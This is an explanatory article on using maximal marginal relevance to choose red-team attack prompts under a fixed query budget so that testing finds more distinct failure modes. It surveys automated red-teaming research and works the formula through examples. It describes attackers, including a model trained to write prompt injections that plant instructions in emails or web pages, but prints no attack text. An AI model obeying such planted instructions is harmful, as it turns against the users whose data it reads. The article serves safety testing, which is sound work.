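# Maximal marginal relevance for selecting red-team prompts: does penalising redundancy find more distinct failures?

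## Choosing attack prompts when only some can be run

Maximal marginal relevance (MMR) is a 1998 rule for re-ordering search results so that the first few do not repeat one another. It picks results one at a time and marks down any candidate that closely resembles one already picked. People who test AI systems for safety often have more attack prompts than they can run, and many of those prompts are rewordings of each other. MMR might help them find more kinds of failure with the same effort. That depends on how such testing works, what it costs and what the testers count as success.

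*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) defines red-teaming as adversarially probing generative AI systems to surface harms. Testers act as hostile users and try to make the system do something it should refuse. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls red-teaming a pillar of AI risk assessment. It reports that human experts and attack algorithms consistently extract harmful behaviour from the most advanced systems, and that the best current practice combines the two. It also warns that red teams sometimes fail to find a vulnerability. One reason is that nobody ran the prompt that would have exposed it.

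### Target, pool and judge

*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes an automated exercise as typically having an attack model, a target and a judge. The target is the AI system under test. The attack model writes prompts, and these, together with any left over from earlier exercises, form the pool from which testers choose. The query budget is the number of prompts they can run on the target. The target returns a response y to each prompt p that is run, and the judge labels y as a failure or not. A prompt that makes the target fail is a hit, and any other prompt is a miss. The attack success rate is the share of prompts run that are hits.

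The judge is usually a classifier or another language model, since few teams can read every response, and its errors affect the results. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) applied eight judges from published work to identical responses. On 520 responses from the model Llama-3, the judges' attack success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, while a human annotator put the rate at 5.0%. One judge had no category for misinformation, and 23 of the 35 real failures it missed across two models were answers to requests for misinformation. When testers count different kinds of failure, such an omission can remove most failures of one kind from the results, whichever prompts they choose.

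People therefore still have to check the judge. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a comparison of how well leading models resist attack, labelled 600 attempts by hand and found that its automated judge had missed 23.6% of the true hits overall and 33% in biology. The false alarm rate was below 5% for every model.

### Why selection matters when prompts are cheap

Writing attack prompts no longer takes much human labour. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest effort so far, a model that OpenAI trained mainly to write prompt injections, which are instructions planted in an email, web page or file for an AI system to read and obey. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on a defending model and uses the outcome to revise it. OpenAI spent about as much computation on this training as on the reinforcement-learning stage (training by reward) of its recent production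 models. In scenarios from a public competition, GPT-Red found more working attacks than human red-teamers had. A smaller project, *AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026), generated attacks on AI assistants, along with the files and web pages needed to stage them, for at most $0.10 per successful attack.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on that same public competition, in which 464 people made 271,588 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. To test which attacks carry over from one model to another, the organisers selected 2,679 successful attempts because they judged it impractical to rerun them all. Trying even that subset on 15 models took about 39,000 runs. An attack did not always work a second time on the model it had first broken, so a tester who wants a reliable answer has to repeat runs. Finding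 successful attacks on a robust model takes even more attempts. Claude Opus 4.5 failed on 0.5% of attempts, or about one in 200.

A single attack can also take many queries. In one assessment of the model Llama Scout, *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) reports averages of 8.6 to 25.4 trials per goal for three automated methods. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) examines how to order attacks from a fixed library of 30 when each harmful request allows at most five attempts. With one simple ordering, attacks on GPT-5.2 used 3,535 tokens (the word fragments providers bill by) per request. The figure rose to 13,321 with a safety filter in front of the model, partly because more attempts failed before the testers succeeded or gave up.

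A team with a few hundred short prompts and one inexpensive target can run everything, so its choice of selection rule makes no difference. The choice starts to matter when running every prompt on every target, with repeats and any human review needed, would take more time or money than the team has. Among the 228 exercises and methods that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, limits ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks of work, and some methods set a fixed number of queries in advance.

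### Similarity ranking

To compare thousands of prompts, testers need a measure of likeness that a computer can calculate. The usual one starts from embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text, in such a way that texts with similar meanings receive similar lists. Cosine similarity then compares two lists: multiply them entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the lengths of the two lists taken as arrows in space. The result is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. With two-number embeddings of length 1, where the division changes nothing, the sums look like this:

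- A = (0.8, 0.6) and B = (0.6, 0.8): 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96
- A = (0.8, 0.6) and C = (0.6, −0.8): 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × (−0.8) = 0

By this measure, prompts A and B are near-copies, and A and C have nothing in common. Real embeddings are much longer; Dziemian and colleagues used 768 numbers per attack. Researchers have no agreed threshold for treating two prompts as the same. Dziemian and colleagues linked pairs of attacks that scored above 0.8, whereas other researchers call only pairs above 0.95 "near-duplicates".

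The measure also compares only the text it is given. *PHANTOM* (2026), a dataset of nearly 30,000 generated attacks on models that read both text and images, contains only 7,826 distinct intents, so some repetition was inevitable. The paper estimated redundancy by grouping similar prompts and counting all but one in each group as redundant. It had to exclude one type of attack, which puts the harmful content in the image, because the accompanying texts shared a template and would have scored close to 100% similar however much the images differed.

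The simplest way to select prompts using embeddings is similarity ranking. The tester first collects known attacks, which are prompts that have made some earlier system fail. The tester then scores each candidate in the pool, for instance by its cosine similarity to the closest known attack, and runs the highest-scoring prompts first until the budget runs out.

This ranking requires no queries to the target and is easy to explain to a colleague or an auditor. Past success also helps predict which attacks will work. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* ordered its library by each attack's earlier success rate. The first attempt succeeded against GPT-5.2 on 36% of harmful requests, and five attempts succeeded on 77%, compared with 5% and 19% in random order. That experiment ranked attack methods by their own records, not new prompts by their similarity to old ones, so it supports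 similarity ranking only indirectly. The advantage can also disappear. With a safety filter in place, the same ordering succeeded within five attempts on only 19% of requests.

Similarity ranking can fill the budget with near-copies, because if one version of an attack resembles a known attack, its rewordings do too and get similar scores. Suppose the budget is four prompts, and the pool contains four rewordings of one attack with scores of 0.93, 0.92, 0.92 and 0.91, plus an unrelated attack with a score of 0.85. The four rewordings fill the budget and the unrelated attack never runs. The score doesn't account for how little the second rewording adds to the first.

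Among the successful attacks in competition data, Dziemian and colleagues found a cluster of 63 built on a single template, all from one participant, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.920. Because of how they formed clusters, no attack outside this one had a similarity above 0.8 with any attack inside it. A tester who had one of the 63 as a known attack and the rest in the pool could use almost an entire budget of several dozen queries on that template.

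Automated attackers tend to fill the pool with similar prompts before selection begins. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, observed that an attack model trained only to succeed ends up repeating nearly identical attacks. Wallace and colleagues later found that early versions of their attacker, trained against a single defender, often collapsed onto a narrow class of attacks, and they introduced a varied group of defenders to prevent this. Li and colleagues report that an unguided generator concentrates on a few familiar pairings out of the 108 combinations of risk and attack strategy that they wanted to cover.

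Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured this narrowing during three separate runs that trained an attack model against a defending model, with success as the only reward. In the first run, the attacker's first-prompt success rate on 26 test requests rose from 4% to 73%, while the share of near-duplicates, at the 0.95 cut-off, rose from 4.5% to 21.2%. By the end, 79% of successful attacks belonged to one family of techniques. The third run ended with a higher success rate, 81%, and a far more even mix of families, so the degree of concentration varies. In every run, the average distance between attacks written for the same request fell by more than a third.

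In the experiments in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), however, the trained attackers that succeeded more often also produced more varied attacks. The prompt template gave the attacker a specific goal and a suggested disguise each time, which probably accounts for much of the variety. Even so, an untrained model produced slightly more varied attacks than the best of the trained ones. How much a tester loses by similarity ranking will therefore depend on where the pool came from.

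### Many hits or many distinct failures

Whether repetition is a loss at all depends on the goal. A tester may want many hits, or may want many distinct failures. The second goal needs a further unit, the failure mode, which is a group of failures with the same underlying cause or kind (how to draw the boundaries of such a group is a hard question of its own). Coverage is the share of failure modes with at least one hit. Imagine a target with eight failure modes and two ways of choosing 100 prompts to run on it:

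| Selection | Hits | Attack success rate | Failure modes found | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copies of one strong attack | 50 | 50% | 1 of 8 | 12.5% |
| A varied set | 10 | 10% | 6 of 8 | 75% |

The first selection has five times the attack success rate of the second, but the second covers six times as many faults. A developer who receives the first set of results may repair a single fault, see all 50 successful prompts fail on a retest, and release a system with seven faults remaining. The second set leaves only two faults undiscovered, though it has fewer examples of each fault, which makes the faults harder to study and their frequency harder to estimate.

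Finding as many successful attacks as possible, even similar ones, is sometimes the right goal. A team checking that an earlier fix still works should run many variants of the attack it was meant to stop, and a team collecting training examples of one weakness can use all the similar attacks it finds. Before a release, when the system's weaknesses are still unknown, distinct failures are more useful. Qiao, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) argue in *EvoFlint* that red-teaming has concentrated on whether a model breaks and neglected how, and in how many ways. Selecting on success rate alone, they write, produces "fifty variants of the same trick".

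The two measures can also differ widely in real data. Claude Opus 4.5 had the strongest record in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, with an attack success rate of 0.5%. Yet the roughly 60 successes in 12,000 attempts were spread across 13 of the 37 scenarios, or 35.1%. A reader who saw only the first percentage would think the model close to secure. Similarly, the 63 near-identical attacks built on one template worked in 21 scenarios between them, so a tester could count them as 21 findings by scenario or perhaps as one by cause.

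It is not always clear which goal a published figure measures. Wallace and colleagues, for example, define attack success rate in one experiment as the percentage of test cases in which at least one attack works. That is closer to coverage than to the share of prompts that succeed, and it rises with the number of attempts allowed. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 66 reported an attack success rate, but only 11 evaluated the diversity of the attacks.

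## How maximal marginal relevance picks prompts

Maximal marginal relevance rescores the remaining candidates after each pick, whereas similarity ranking scores every candidate only once. A prompt's score therefore drops once a similar prompt has been selected. *The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries* (Carbonell and Goldstein, 1998), a two-page conference poster with preliminary results, set out the rule for search engines. *Summarization* (Goldstein and Carbonell, 1998), a longer workshop paper from that October, described the experiments more fully. The motivating example was a reporter who searches a news archive for airline disasters and finds that the first thirty or so results all concern the same crash.

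### The formula

At each step, MMR picks the item D with the largest value of

**λ · Sim₁(D, Q) − (1 − λ) · max Sim₂(D, D′)**

where D ranges over the items not yet picked and the maximum is over every item D′ already picked. The symbols carry over to attack prompts as follows:

| Symbol | In document search | In prompt selection |
|---|---|---|
| C | the whole document collection | the pool |
| Q | the user's query | the known attacks |
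| R | the shortlist: documents relevant enough to consider | the candidates most similar to known attacks |
| S | documents already picked | prompts already picked |
| Sim₁ | similarity of a document to the query | similarity of a prompt to the known attacks |
| Sim₂ | similarity of two documents | similarity of two prompts |
| λ | weight between 0 and 1 | the same |

The relevance term raises a prompt's score the more it resembles known attacks. The redundancy penalty then subtracts the prompt's similarity to the closest prompt already picked. At λ = 1 the penalty vanishes and MMR ranks prompts only by their similarity to known attacks, while at λ = 0 it considers only how different a prompt is from those already picked.

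The penalty uses a candidate's maximum similarity to the prompts already picked, so one close match is enough to make it large. If a candidate has a similarity of 0.9 to one earlier pick and 0.1 to nine others, the formula uses 0.9. An average over the ten picks would be 0.18, and the near-copy would receive almost no penalty.

Sim₁ and Sim₂ may be the same measure, such as cosine similarity, or different ones. Goldstein and Carbonell suggested using a more accurate measure that takes more computation for the shortlist, which is much smaller than the collection.

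Software packages differ in the direction of the weight λ. LangChain, a widely used library for building language-model applications, follows the 1998 convention in its *max_marginal_relevance_search* function, in which 1 gives the least diversity. OpenSearch, as described in *Vector search with MMR reranking*, applies λ to the penalty instead, so 1 gives the most. A setting of 0.7 in OpenSearch is therefore equivalent to 0.3 in the formula above. Both packages default to 0.5, where the direction makes no difference, so a tester may notice the discrepancy only after changing the setting.

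### From documents to prompts

A searcher usually has one query, but a tester has many known attacks and must combine a prompt's similarities to them into one relevance score. Using only the similarity to the closest known attack, as similarity ranking usually does, gives a high score to any prompt that strongly resembles one past success. Averaging the similarities favours prompts that slightly resemble all the known attacks. With ten known attacks, a prompt with a similarity of 0.9 to one and 0.1 to the rest averages 0.18, so it ranks below a prompt with a similarity of 0.3 to all ten. The closest-attack measure reverses that order, scoring the first prompt 0.9 and the second 0.3. If the known attacks are varied, the closest-attack measure is safer, because averaging can give a low rank to a prompt that resembles only the rarest of them.

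A larger difference between document search and red-teaming is how closely relevance matches the goal. In search, relevance to the query is roughly what the user wants. In red-teaming, resemblance to a known attack only suggests that a prompt will work, and the target may have been fixed against those attacks.

*Simple Meta-Learning for HPO and CASH Using Performance Representations* (2026) makes a similar substitution in another field. It uses MMR to decide which configuration of a machine-learning model to try next on a new task, where there is also no query. In the simplest version, a configuration's relevance is its average performance on earlier tasks, and the penalty is its similarity to the configurations already tried on the new one. The set S therefore starts with the configurations already tried. A red team that has run fifty prompts on the target can likewise put them in S before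 the first pick, so that MMR penalises similar prompts.

### The loop and its cost

In pseudocode, with k for the number of prompts to pick:

```
INPUT: candidates R, known attacks Q, number of picks k, weight λ

for each prompt p in R:
    rel[p] = similarity of p to the closest attack in Q

s = the prompt in R with the highest rel
move s from R to the list S
for each p left in R:
    red[p] = similarity of p to s

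while S holds fewer than k prompts:
    s = the prompt in R with the highest λ·rel[p] − (1−λ)·red[p]
    move s from R to S
    for each p left in R:
        red[p] = the larger of red[p] and the similarity of p to s

run the prompts in S on the target
```

The first pick needs its own rule because there are no earlier picks to compare it with. The pseudocode takes the most relevant prompt, as *Constrained Dominant Sets for Multimodal Document Question Answering* (2026) does. *Know Thy Reasoner* (2026), which uses MMR to choose among a language model's partial solutions, sets the penalty to zero until it has picked something. Both rules give the same first pick when λ is above 0. When λ is 0, the second rule gives every candidate a score of zero, so the first pick depends on how the program breaks ties.

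Maximal marginal relevance selects the full list of prompts before any of them is run on the target model, so the target's responses don't affect the selection. For example, the third prompt stays the same even if the second doesn't produce a failure.

Estimates of the running time vary with how much the program stores. A plain version compares every remaining candidate with every earlier pick in each round. *Diversity-Aware k-Maximum Inner Product Search Revisited* (2024) gives O(ndk²) for a greedy method of this kind, so the work grows in proportion to the number of candidates n, the length of the embeddings d and the square of the number of picks k. Gao, Deng and Zhang (2024), in *Vector Retrieval with Similarity and Diversity*, give a higher figure, k × n², because they count the earlier picks as though there were as many of them as candidates. The pseudocode avoids most of this work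 by storing each candidate's highest similarity so far, as red[p], and comparing the candidate only with the newest pick. That takes about n × k comparisons, which matches the O(n·K) that *Structural Learning of Diverse Ranking* (2015) gives for greedy selection.

For 200 picks from 10,000 candidates, the plain version needs about 200 million comparisons and the stored version about 2 million. An ordinary computer can do the 2 million in seconds, which is very little time compared with running 200 prompts on a target and checking the responses.

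### Six prompts and three picks

A small invented pool shows the effect of the weight. It contains six prompts and the budget allows three. Prompts a1, a2 and a3 are rewordings of one attack (family A), b1 and c1 are different attacks, and d1 has little in common with anything. Their relevance, meaning similarity to the closest known attack, is:

| a1 | a2 | a3 | b1 | c1 | d1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
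| 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.20 |

The similarity is 0.95 between any two members of family A, 0.40 between A and b1, 0.30 between A and c1, and 0.35 between b1 and c1. The similarity between d1 and every other prompt is 0.10.

The first pick is a1 at all four weights considered here, because it has the highest relevance. For the second pick at λ = 0.7, a2 scores 0.7 × 0.88 − 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.331, and b1 scores 0.7 × 0.70 − 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.370. So b1 overtakes a2 despite its much lower relevance. The same sum for every candidate and weight gives these scores for the second pick, with the winner in bold:

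| Prompt | λ = 0.9 | λ = 0.7 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a2 | **0.697** | 0.331 | −0.035 | −0.401 |
| a3 | 0.670 | 0.310 | −0.050 | −0.410 |
| b1 | 0.590 | **0.370** | **0.150** | −0.070 |
| c1 | 0.465 | 0.295 | 0.125 | −0.045 |
| d1 | 0.170 | 0.110 | 0.050 | **−0.010** |

The penalties then change to take account of the second pick. Where that pick was b1, the closest pick to c1 is now b1 (0.35) and no longer a1 (0.30), so c1 drops from 0.295 to 0.280 at λ = 0.7 and from 0.125 to 0.100 at λ = 0.5. All the other scores stay as they were, since the second pick is no closer to those candidates than a1 already was. For the third pick:

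| Prompt | λ = 0.9 | λ = 0.7 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a2 | picked | **0.331** | −0.035 | −0.401 |
| a3 | **0.670** | 0.310 | −0.050 | −0.410 |
| b1 | 0.590 | picked | picked | −0.070 |
| c1 | 0.465 | 0.280 | **0.100** | **−0.045** |
| d1 | 0.170 | 0.110 | 0.050 | picked |

Now suppose that the target fails on families A, B and C, each for its own reason, and handles d1 correctly:

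| λ | Picks, in order | Hits | Distinct failures found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | a1, a2, a3 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.7 | a1, b1, a2 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.5 | a1, b1, c1 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.3 | a1, d1, c1 | 2 | 2 |

The first three settings all have an attack success rate of 100%, although one finds three times as many distinct failures as another. Lowering λ helps until it reaches 0.3, where the penalty is so strong that d1 is selected simply because it is unlike a1. A tester who set 0.7 in OpenSearch, expecting the selection in the second row of the table, would get the one in the fourth.

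The winning score at λ = 0.3 is negative, but this has no special meaning in MMR, which has no stopping point and picks the best remaining candidate however low its score. A tester who can run six prompts would run all six at any λ, and only the order would differ.

The example doesn't show that 0.5 is a good value in general (the next section covers how to choose one), and the same picks can give different counts on another target. *Finding the Right Balance* (Brouillette, Kagabo and colleagues, 2026) includes a real query for which 0.5 was too low. The query came from HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require two Wikipedia articles, and it needed "1925 Birthday Honours" and "George V". Similarity ranking returned five Birthday Honours lists from different years and missed "George V". MMR at 0.5 removed the repetition by keeping the 1925 list and replacing the other four with articles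 on Edward VII, George Champagne, Julius Meinl V and a Marquess of Bath, but it still missed "George V".

At the same weight, the penalty can also be too weak to keep out a near-copy, as Gao and colleagues show with a geometric argument. Embeddings can be drawn as arrows on a flat page, with a known attack at 0 degrees and the first pick at 20. A near-copy of that pick at 25 degrees has a relevance of 0.906 and a similarity to the pick of 0.996, so it scores −0.045 at λ = 0.5. A very different prompt at 60 degrees has a relevance of 0.500 and a similarity of 0.766, so it scores −0.133 and ranks below the near-copy. When all the remaining candidates lie beyond the first pick on the same side of the known attack, MMR at 0.5 follows the order of relevance. The penalty has an effect when a candidate lies on the other side. A prompt at −25 degrees is as relevant as the near-copy, but its similarity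 to the first pick is only 0.707, so it scores 0.100.

### The shortlist

In the 1998 definition, MMR reorders only the documents that a search engine has already retrieved from the collection. These are the documents above a relevance threshold, which can be a minimum score or a fixed number of documents. Search engines need this first step because they cannot compare millions of documents with one another for every query. LangChain fetches 20 items by default and returns 4. OpenSearch fetches three times as many items as the user asks for.

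MMR cannot find a failure at any λ if no prompt in the shortlist triggers it. In the six-prompt example, a shortlist of the three most relevant prompts contains only a1, a2 and a3, so MMR finds one failure at every λ. A shortlist of four adds b1, so MMR can find at most two failures.

Redundancy makes the problem worse, because near-copies crowd the shortlist just as they crowd a similarity ranking. If a tester knows only one attack, from Dziemian and colleagues' set of 63 near-copies, and asks OpenSearch for 20 prompts, the other 62 near-copies could fill all 60 places on the shortlist. Lowering λ would then give the tester the 20 least similar rewordings of the same attack.

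The loss is measurable in document search. Brouillette and colleagues used several selection methods to choose five passages for each HotpotQA question from the same shortlist of about 100. Roughly 5% of the passages needed to answer the questions were not in the shortlists, so no method or setting could recover them. The retrieval system was a strong one, built for such questions. Similarity to known attacks may well be a poorer guide to what breaks a new target, in which case the shortlist would miss a larger share of failures.

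A shortlist also helps by removing the irrelevant prompts that a strong penalty would otherwise favour. In the example, a shortlist of five excludes d1, and MMR at λ = 0.3 then picks a1, c1 and b1 and finds all three failures. Gao and colleagues assume such a cut because they see little practical value in diversity among items unrelated to the query.

Red teams can choose to run MMR on their whole pool, which search engines often cannot do. A pool of 10,000 prompts is small enough, though it takes the 2 million comparisons above. Testers who keep a package's default limit could therefore remove it, but they would then rely on the weight alone to keep out prompts like d1. Goldstein and Carbonell compromised when they summarised groups of news articles, shortlisting the most relevant sentences from each article separately so that every article had a chance to contribute.

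### What the 1998 experiments tested

Goldstein and Carbonell first checked that the rule reorders results as intended. They searched a collection of Reuters articles for Brazil's external debt and listed the top 20 at λ of 1, 0.7 and 0.3. Two of the articles were duplicates, ranked eighth and ninth by relevance alone (λ = 1). At both lower weights, the first copy rose to sixth and the second fell to 19th. An article ranked last by relevance rose to 16th at 0.7 and ninth at 0.3. All three lists contain the same 20 articles because the rule only reorders the shortlist.

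They then ran a pilot study with five undergraduates, who carried out nine search tasks. The students used both the standard ranking and MMR at λ = 0.5, labelled "method R" and "method S", without knowing how either ordered its results. Most preferred MMR, which they thought gave the broadest and most interesting topics. For a final task they could use either method, and four of the five chose MMR. The fifth preferred the standard ranking because it kept similar stories together.

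If five people chose at random, four or more would vote for MMR about 19% of the time. Goldstein and Carbonell called the study too small to show significant trends in how quickly users found a known item or how much they found. The study recorded which method readers preferred, and readers can see at a glance that two articles are the same and skip one. It did not count how many different things each method found, which is the figure a red team needs.

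Another experiment tested whether the penalty makes the selected text less relevant. The task was to summarise a news article by extracting sentences that were relevant to a query and did not repeat one another. Three assessors had marked the relevant sentences in 50 articles on one topic, and Goldstein and Carbonell used these marks to calculate precision, the share of a summary's sentences that were relevant. In summaries a tenth as long as the article, precision was 78% at λ = 1, 76% at 0.7 and 74% at 0.3. In summaries a quarter as long as the article, it was 74%, 73% and 74% at the same values of λ. None of the differences was statistically significant.

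Precision corresponds to the attack success rate, so this result suggests that a tester might add variety without losing many hits. The support is weak, because the calculation used at most 23 of the 50 articles, and a real loss of several points could go unnoticed in so small a sample. Relevant sentences were also easy to find. Taking the opening sentences of each article gave a precision of 74% for the short summaries and 60% for the longer ones, so a sentence that MMR swapped in had a good chance of being relevant regardless of why it was chosen. If a model fails on only one attempt in 200, a randomly chosen replacement would almost always be a miss.

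MMR-based software scored highest for summaries that answered a query in a government-run comparison of 15 summarisation systems. Carbonell and Goldstein cautioned that the systems differed in summary length and other settings, which makes it hard to attribute the result to the redundancy penalty.

Experiments on summarising multiple articles come closest to counting distinct failures. From a group of news stories about resistance to apartheid, Goldstein and Carbonell extracted ten sentences at λ = 1 and ten at λ = 0.3, and found 20% more clearly distinct statements in the λ = 0.3 set. In *Multi-Document Summarization By Sentence Extraction*, Goldstein, Mittal and colleagues (2000) repeated the comparison with 200 articles on the same subject and found 60% more at λ = 0.3. Seven of the ten sentences extracted at λ = 1 mentioned that the African National Congress was fighting to overthrow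 the government, compared with two at λ = 0.3. The λ = 1 set also included one sentence twice, word for word.

This is the right kind of measurement for a tester who cares about coverage, but both counts concern a single topic, and the researchers did the counting themselves. The 2000 version also had a more elaborate penalty, which marked down sentences from articles and groups of passages already represented in the summary, and those additions may explain some of the rise from 20% to 60%. Unlike a new sentence in a summary, which always adds some content, a new prompt may have no effect on the target.

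Carbonell and Goldstein advised starting with a small λ, such as 0.3, to get an overview of the material around the query, then reformulating the query around the most important parts and searching again with a larger λ, such as 0.7. They said that their pilot study reinforced this advice, and one student did describe using MMR to find a topic and the standard ranking to gather closely related articles. But they tested MMR only at 0.5 in the pilot, so the values 0.3 and 0.7 come from the researchers' own experience.

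For a red team, the natural equivalent is to run a varied first batch and then treat its hits as the new known attacks. In the six-prompt example, the first batch at λ = 0.3 is a1, d1 and c1, with hits on a1 and c1. Relevance now means similarity to the closer of those two hits, which is 0.95 for a2 and a3 and 0.40 for b1. At λ = 0.7, with the first batch still counting as already picked, a2 and a3 each score 0.7 × 0.95 − 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.38, and b1 scores 0.7 × 0.40 − 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.16. The second batch begins with two rewordings of an attack that has already worked. This order is useful for studying a failure in depth, which is close to what Carbonell and Goldstein had in mind, but it puts b1, the only prompt that would reveal the third failure, last.

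## What the rule maximises and how to set its weight

Carbonell and Goldstein recommended weights without deriving them from a goal, but a tester who wants coverage can derive a weight by working out how much each new prompt adds to coverage. The resulting rule has the form of MMR with λ = 0.5, but its redundancy penalty depends on whether two prompts expose the same failure mode rather than on whether their texts are alike.

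### From coverage to a weight of 0.5

Suppose that every prompt in the pool triggers exactly one failure mode, and that the tester gives each mode t a weight w(t) before testing. The weight might reflect how serious the failure would be, or how likely the target is to have it. The value of a selection is the total weight of the modes it covers. A new prompt p from mode t adds w(t) if the mode is still uncovered, and nothing otherwise:

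**gain from p = w(t) − w(t) · max same(p, s)**

Here same(p, s) is 1 if p and s belong to the same failure mode and 0 otherwise, and the maximum is over every prompt s already picked. The first term is relevance and the second is the redundancy penalty. Both have a coefficient of 1, and halving the whole expression doesn't change which prompt ranks first, so this is MMR at λ = 0.5. If the penalty were a sum instead of a maximum, a third prompt from a covered mode would have a gain of −w(t), even though adding it doesn't reduce coverage.

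Suppose three failure modes have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The pool has two prompts from the first mode and one from each of the others, and the budget allows three. At any λ above 0, the first pick comes from the heaviest mode. At λ = 0.5, the other prompt from that mode then scores 0, so prompts from the two uncovered modes fill the remaining places. At λ = 0.7, the repeat scores 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.20. The prompt from the mode with weight 0.3 scores 0.21 and is still picked second, but the prompt from the mode with weight 0.2 scores only 0.14, so the repeat takes the last place. Any λ between 0 and 0.5 also covers all three modes, because repeats then score below zero and prompts from new modes score above it.

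Text similarity is a less reliable basis for the penalty. In the six-prompt example, λ = 0.3 selected a miss because the penalty lowered the scores of two useful prompts that moderately resembled the first pick. The coverage goal would not have penalised them, since they exposed different failures. Testers use text similarity as a substitute because they don't know the failure modes before they run the prompts, so the argument for 0.5 is only as strong as the match between similar text and shared failures.

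Sanner, Guo and colleagues, in *Diverse Retrieval via Greedy Optimization of Expected 1-call@k*, derived a similar rule from a problem in document search. A user wants one subtopic, the search engine doesn't know which, and the goal is for at least one of the k results to be relevant. Here w(t) is the probability that the user wants subtopic t. The equivalent for a red team is a target with one hidden fault. Then w(t) is the probability that the fault is t, and the value of a selection is the chance that it finds the fault.

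### Wanting several examples of a failure

One example may not be enough to diagnose a fault. Lim, Sanner and Guo (2012), in *On the Mathematical Relationship between Expected n-call@k and the Relevance vs. Diversity*, extended the result to a user who wants at least n relevant documents among k. Their argument has four steps:

1. The k-th pick affects the outcome only if exactly n − 1 of the earlier picks are relevant. With n or more the user already has enough, and with fewer than n − 1 a single addition can't make up the shortfall.
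2. They assume that each document covers one subtopic and that both the document's subtopic and the user's are certain, so every probability is 0 or 1.
3. With m relevant documents already picked, they count the combinations in which the relevance term and the penalty apply, and obtain λ = n/(m + 1).
4. They assume that m is about equal to n, which gives λ = n/(n + 1).

The final formula doesn't depend on k:

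| Relevant items wanted (n) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = n/(n + 1) | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.90 |

In this model all n relevant documents match the same subtopic, so for a red team n = 3 means three examples of one failure. A tester who wants one example each of three different failures should use n = 1.

The third step conflicts with the coverage calculation. For n = 1 it gives λ = 1/(m + 1), which falls from 0.5 after one relevant pick to 0.33 after two and 0.25 after three, whereas the coverage goal gives 0.5 every time. They differ because the formula counts the penalty once for each relevant earlier pick, but a maximum applies only once. Replacing m with n in the fourth step hides the difference at n = 1. For n = 2, a third relevant pick still scores 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 at λ = 2/3, even though the user has enough after two and a third adds nothing.

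The assumption of certainty is also awkward, because there would be no reason to diversify the results if the user's subtopic were known. The calculation for n = 1 doesn't need this assumption. The formula is safer as a rule of thumb that λ should be higher when a tester wants more examples of each failure.

### Setting the weight for text similarity

When the penalty uses text similarity, researchers usually find a weight by trial. *Constrained Dominant Sets for Multimodal Document Question Answering*, which includes MMR as a comparison method, tries λ values of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and reports the best result. This favours MMR, because a tester has to choose λ before knowing which value will do best.

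In *MUSS*, which describes a selection method developed at Amazon, Nguyen and Kan (2025) recommend the λ at which a selection's score correlates most strongly with the measure that matters in the application. For a red team that measure is coverage, which the team can calculate from the results of a past exercise. Suppose it once ran all 1,000 prompts in a pool and sorted the hits into failure modes. It can apply MMR to that pool at nine values of λ, select 100 prompts each time and count the modes each selection would have found, without running any new queries. The best value may not suit a new target, a different embedding model or a pool with fewer near-copies, so the team should check it on a second exercise before relying on it.

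The weight can also be calculated from the pool. *AdaGReS* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) selects passages for a language model to read, using a penalty that adds up a candidate's similarities to all earlier picks. It sets the penalty's weight, β, so that an average candidate adds nothing once the selection reaches its expected size. With relevance at full weight, β is roughly the mean relevance divided by the product of the selection's size and the mean similarity. For a mean relevance of 0.6, a mean similarity of 0.3 and 20 picks, β is 0.6 / (20 × 0.3) = 0.1. For 100 picks, it is 0.02.

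The weight has to fall because the sum of similarities grows with every pick. A candidate with a similarity of 0.3 to each of 20 earlier picks has a total of 6, while the maximum, which MMR uses, is still 0.3. The formula for β therefore can't be used to set λ. The formula also uses only the texts, so it would give the same weight for a target with one failure mode as for a target with fifty.

### How close greedy selection comes to the best choice

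MMR is a greedy method: it takes the best candidate at each step and never undoes a choice. Greedy selection is optimal if every prompt belongs to one known failure mode, because picking the heaviest uncovered mode each time gives the best possible selection. It can miss the best selection when a prompt may expose several modes. Suppose the budget is two prompts, all modes have equal weight, and three candidates cover modes 1–3, modes 4–6 and modes 2–5. The greedy method starts with the prompt that covers four modes, and either remaining prompt adds only one more, for a total of five. The other two prompts together cover all six.

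This loss is limited. *A Class of Submodular Functions for Document Summarization* (Lin and Bilmes, 2011) draws on a 1978 theorem that greedy selection achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible score if the score is monotone and submodular. Monotone means that adding an item never lowers the score, and submodular means that an item never adds more to a larger selection than to a smaller one contained in it. Coverage meets both conditions. But the theorem applies to the score as the tester defines it, so if the assumed failure modes are wrong, a selection that achieves 63% of the best score may find a much smaller share of the real failures.

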